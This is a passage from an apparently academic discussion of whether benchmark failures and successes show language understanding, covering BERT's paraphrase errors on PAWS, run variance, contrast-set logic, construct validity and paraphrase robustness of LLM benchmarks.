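where α runs from 0 to 1. If the mixtures work about as well as the originals, the two models probably represent similar solutions. If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier. Juneja and colleagues grouped the QQP models by these barriers, using only ordinary QQP questions, and found that a model's group strongly predicted its accuracy on PAWS. Longer training did not bring the groups together. Models near the boundary sometimes moved towards the group that generalised better, but those near the centre of either group stayed there.

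BERT's average accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS is well established. Zhang and colleagues reported 33.5%, *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal* reported 32.9%, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues reported 32.2%. Utama and colleagues' figures are averages of five runs that differed by well under a point. An unlucky training run can't explain all of these results.

There is less evidence for other edits. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs for each score but did not report how much the runs varied on the edited Quora pairs. DABERT beat BERT by 12 points on antonym swaps. If individual runs had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of five would have a standard error of about 6, and a 12-point lead would be only just convincing. The lead would be clear if the standard deviation were 2 points.

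Variation in accuracy between runs does not always mean that the models learned different rules. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning on MRPC. The smaller BERT model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar pairs, so most of the variation came from which pairs happened to be in the test set. For the larger BERT model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between the trained models.

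Choosing the best run on a validation set therefore helps little with the smaller model. The 15% of its runs that scored highest on validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data. Choosing runs by their accuracy on ordinary data is even less likely to find a model that handles edited pairs, since McCoy and colleagues' models scored almost the same on ordinary data.

### From failing the test to not understanding

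Researchers often take a large accuracy gap as evidence that a model does not understand what sentences mean. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model gives the wrong answer to most of the edited pairs.
2. The labels are right, and they follow the definition of paraphrase that the model learned.
3. Understanding two sentences is enough to tell whether they mean the same.
4. A model that can tell whether they mean the same will answer accordingly.

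If all four are true, the model does not understand most of the edited sentences.

The first premise is true of BERT on PAWS after training on QQP, and other details support the argument more strongly than the accuracy alone. BERT answers "same" about equally often whether or not the meaning has changed. People can easily tell, without special training, that flights from New York to Florida are not flights from Florida to New York. And one rule, that shared words indicate shared meaning, predicts both BERT's success on ordinary QQP pairs and its failure on reordered ones. This suggests that BERT learned the rule instead of how to compare meanings, as a teacher would reasonably conclude about a student who solved only the problems where a particular trick worked.

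The second premise is open to doubt when datasets define paraphrase loosely. MRPC's judges accepted pairs in which one sentence adds a detail, so a model trained on their labels will accept some pairs that a strict test marks as different. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal* cites a definition that requires different wording. Under that definition, a sentence is not a paraphrase of itself, and BERT would be right to reject identical questions. The paper also points out that some search systems should return questions with the opposite meaning.

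This defence is good for small differences, such as an inserted adverb. It is weak for BERT's errors on PAWS, because hardly anyone would count requests for opposite journeys as the same, and at least four of five raters agreed on every pair. Wrong labels are no defence either, since they would have to affect most of the test.

Human error is relevant to the third premise, because people who understand sentences still misjudge some pairs when they read quickly or miss a changed word. In PAWS, individual raters agreed with the majority on 92.0% of the swapped Quora pairs, before the researchers removed the disputed ones. This figure slightly overstates their accuracy, because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on examples that other team members had written. They scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, but on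 a reading comprehension dataset their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%.

A reader who understands the text may still have a gap of a few points, so a fair test compares a model's gap with people's gap, not with zero. BERT's gap of 57 points is far larger, and almost all of its errors are of one kind.

The fourth premise is the weakest for a model like BERT, which has to learn the task from labelled question pairs, without an instruction to compare meanings. Utama and colleagues found that word-overlap features alone can label almost 80% of QQP's training pairs correctly. A model could represent the direction of a journey accurately and still learn from such data that direction doesn't affect the label. A person who saw only the labelled pairs, in an unfamiliar language and without instructions, might also end up counting shared words.

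BERT's large improvement after training on PAWS pairs supports this reply, since its design and pretraining evidently let it learn the distinction.

A defender of the original argument could reply that BERT needed thousands of examples. If it already understood the sentences, a few should have been enough to show it the task. This is reasonable, but it assumes that fine-tuning can efficiently connect existing knowledge to a new task, which may not be true. In Liu and colleagues' inoculation experiments, ESIM needed only 100 examples to handle the phrase "and true is true", but that doesn't mean it understood the phrase beforehand.

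The evidence supports only the conclusion that BERT, after fine-tuning on QQP, does not reliably use word order when judging whether questions are duplicates. This makes it a poor choice for a website that needs to distinguish questions by their word order. A score from the fine-tuned classifier does not establish whether BERT's pretrained representations amount to some understanding of word order.

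With large language models, by contrast, the prompt can state the task in words. If a model can follow an instruction to ignore wording and compare meanings, but still accepts a sentence with a changed number as a paraphrase, the error is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding of the task. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for these models, although their answers also depend on how the prompt defines "the same".

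### From passing the test to understanding

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model understands than failing is evidence that it doesn't. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Like any finite test, they can show that a model gets some examples near the original wrong, but not that it gets all of them right, because nobody can write and label every possible edit.

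A pass still provides some evidence that a model compares meanings. Suppose such a model would pass a test with probability 0.95, and a model that uses a shortcut would pass with probability 0.30. A pass then about triples the odds that the model compares meanings rather than using the shortcut. If both models had trained on similar edits, the shortcut model might pass with probability 0.90, and a pass would barely change those odds. BERT's perfect score on HANS is weak evidence for this reason, because the model had trained on the HANS templates.

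The number of test pairs also limits the conclusion. If a model gets all n randomly chosen pairs right, its true error rate e could be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that error rate would still get every pair right about 5% of the time, which is (1 − e)ⁿ. After 300 correct answers, e is probably below 1%. But this applies only to pairs made in the same way. Results on antonym swaps don't show how the model handles changed numbers, and even results on swapping "boy" and "girl" are only weak evidence of how it handles "hot" and "cold".

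Passing several unrelated kinds of test is much better evidence that a model compares meanings than passing one kind, because a single shortcut is unlikely to work for all of them. The model would need separate shortcuts for antonyms, respelled numbers, reordered names and double negations. With enough kinds of test, it becomes more plausible that the model compares meanings than that it has learned so many shortcuts, at least for the kinds of sentence tested.

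### What benchmarks validly measure

Psychologists face a similar problem when they use a questionnaire to measure something they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They call a test's success at measuring what it should measure construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to benchmarks for large language models and distinguishes several aspects of it. They are useful for judging an antonym test:

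- Face validity: the test looks reasonable, since a reader who doesn't notice that "late" has become "early" has missed the meaning.
- Content validity: the test should cover all the important kinds of antonym. TextFlint's does not, because it leaves out verbs and most common adjectives.
- Convergent validity: models that do well should also do well on other antonym tests. ESIM scored 84% on one set of antonyms in SNLI sentences and 70% on another, which is not encouraging.
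- Discriminant validity: the score should not depend on something else. A set with only one correct label fails here, because its score rises with any tendency to answer "different".
- Criterion validity: the score should predict a result that matters in practice, such as how often a website merges questions that it should keep apart.

Researchers seldom make these distinctions when they report scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that they mostly treat a benchmark result as the ability itself, for example by calling a good score on mathematics problems "mathematical reasoning". Treating scores this way also means reading a low score on 677 edited questions as a lack of understanding.

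Rewording a benchmark's questions directly tests how much a score depends on the exact text. Lunardi and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. On average, the 34 models tested gave different answers to different versions of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of the models did better on the original wording than on typical paraphrases, and only one did worse.

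Rewording the benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how good they are. However, average accuracy in their study ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording is unlikely to reverse the order of models that far apart. Developers usually choose between models with similar scores, whose order could change even when the overall correlation is high.

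The models' accuracy may have dropped because they handle new wording badly or because they saw the original questions during training. Drops were somewhat more common on older benchmarks, which would fit the second explanation, but six benchmarks are too few to establish a trend. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question's meaning, since the researchers checked them mainly against the models' own patterns of answers.

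*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on sets of carefully checked paraphrases. Rewording changed the answers to up to 23% of questions from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and up to 47% of the sets received conflicting answers. Many of the changes were improvements, so average accuracy can stay almost the same while individual answers change. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered every version correctly, scores fell well below ordinary accuracy.

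Which score is more valid depends on the use. Someone who asks a question once cares about average accuracy over the ways people might phrase it. A website that merges duplicate questions needs the same answer whichever user's wording it compares, so the stricter score is the better guide.
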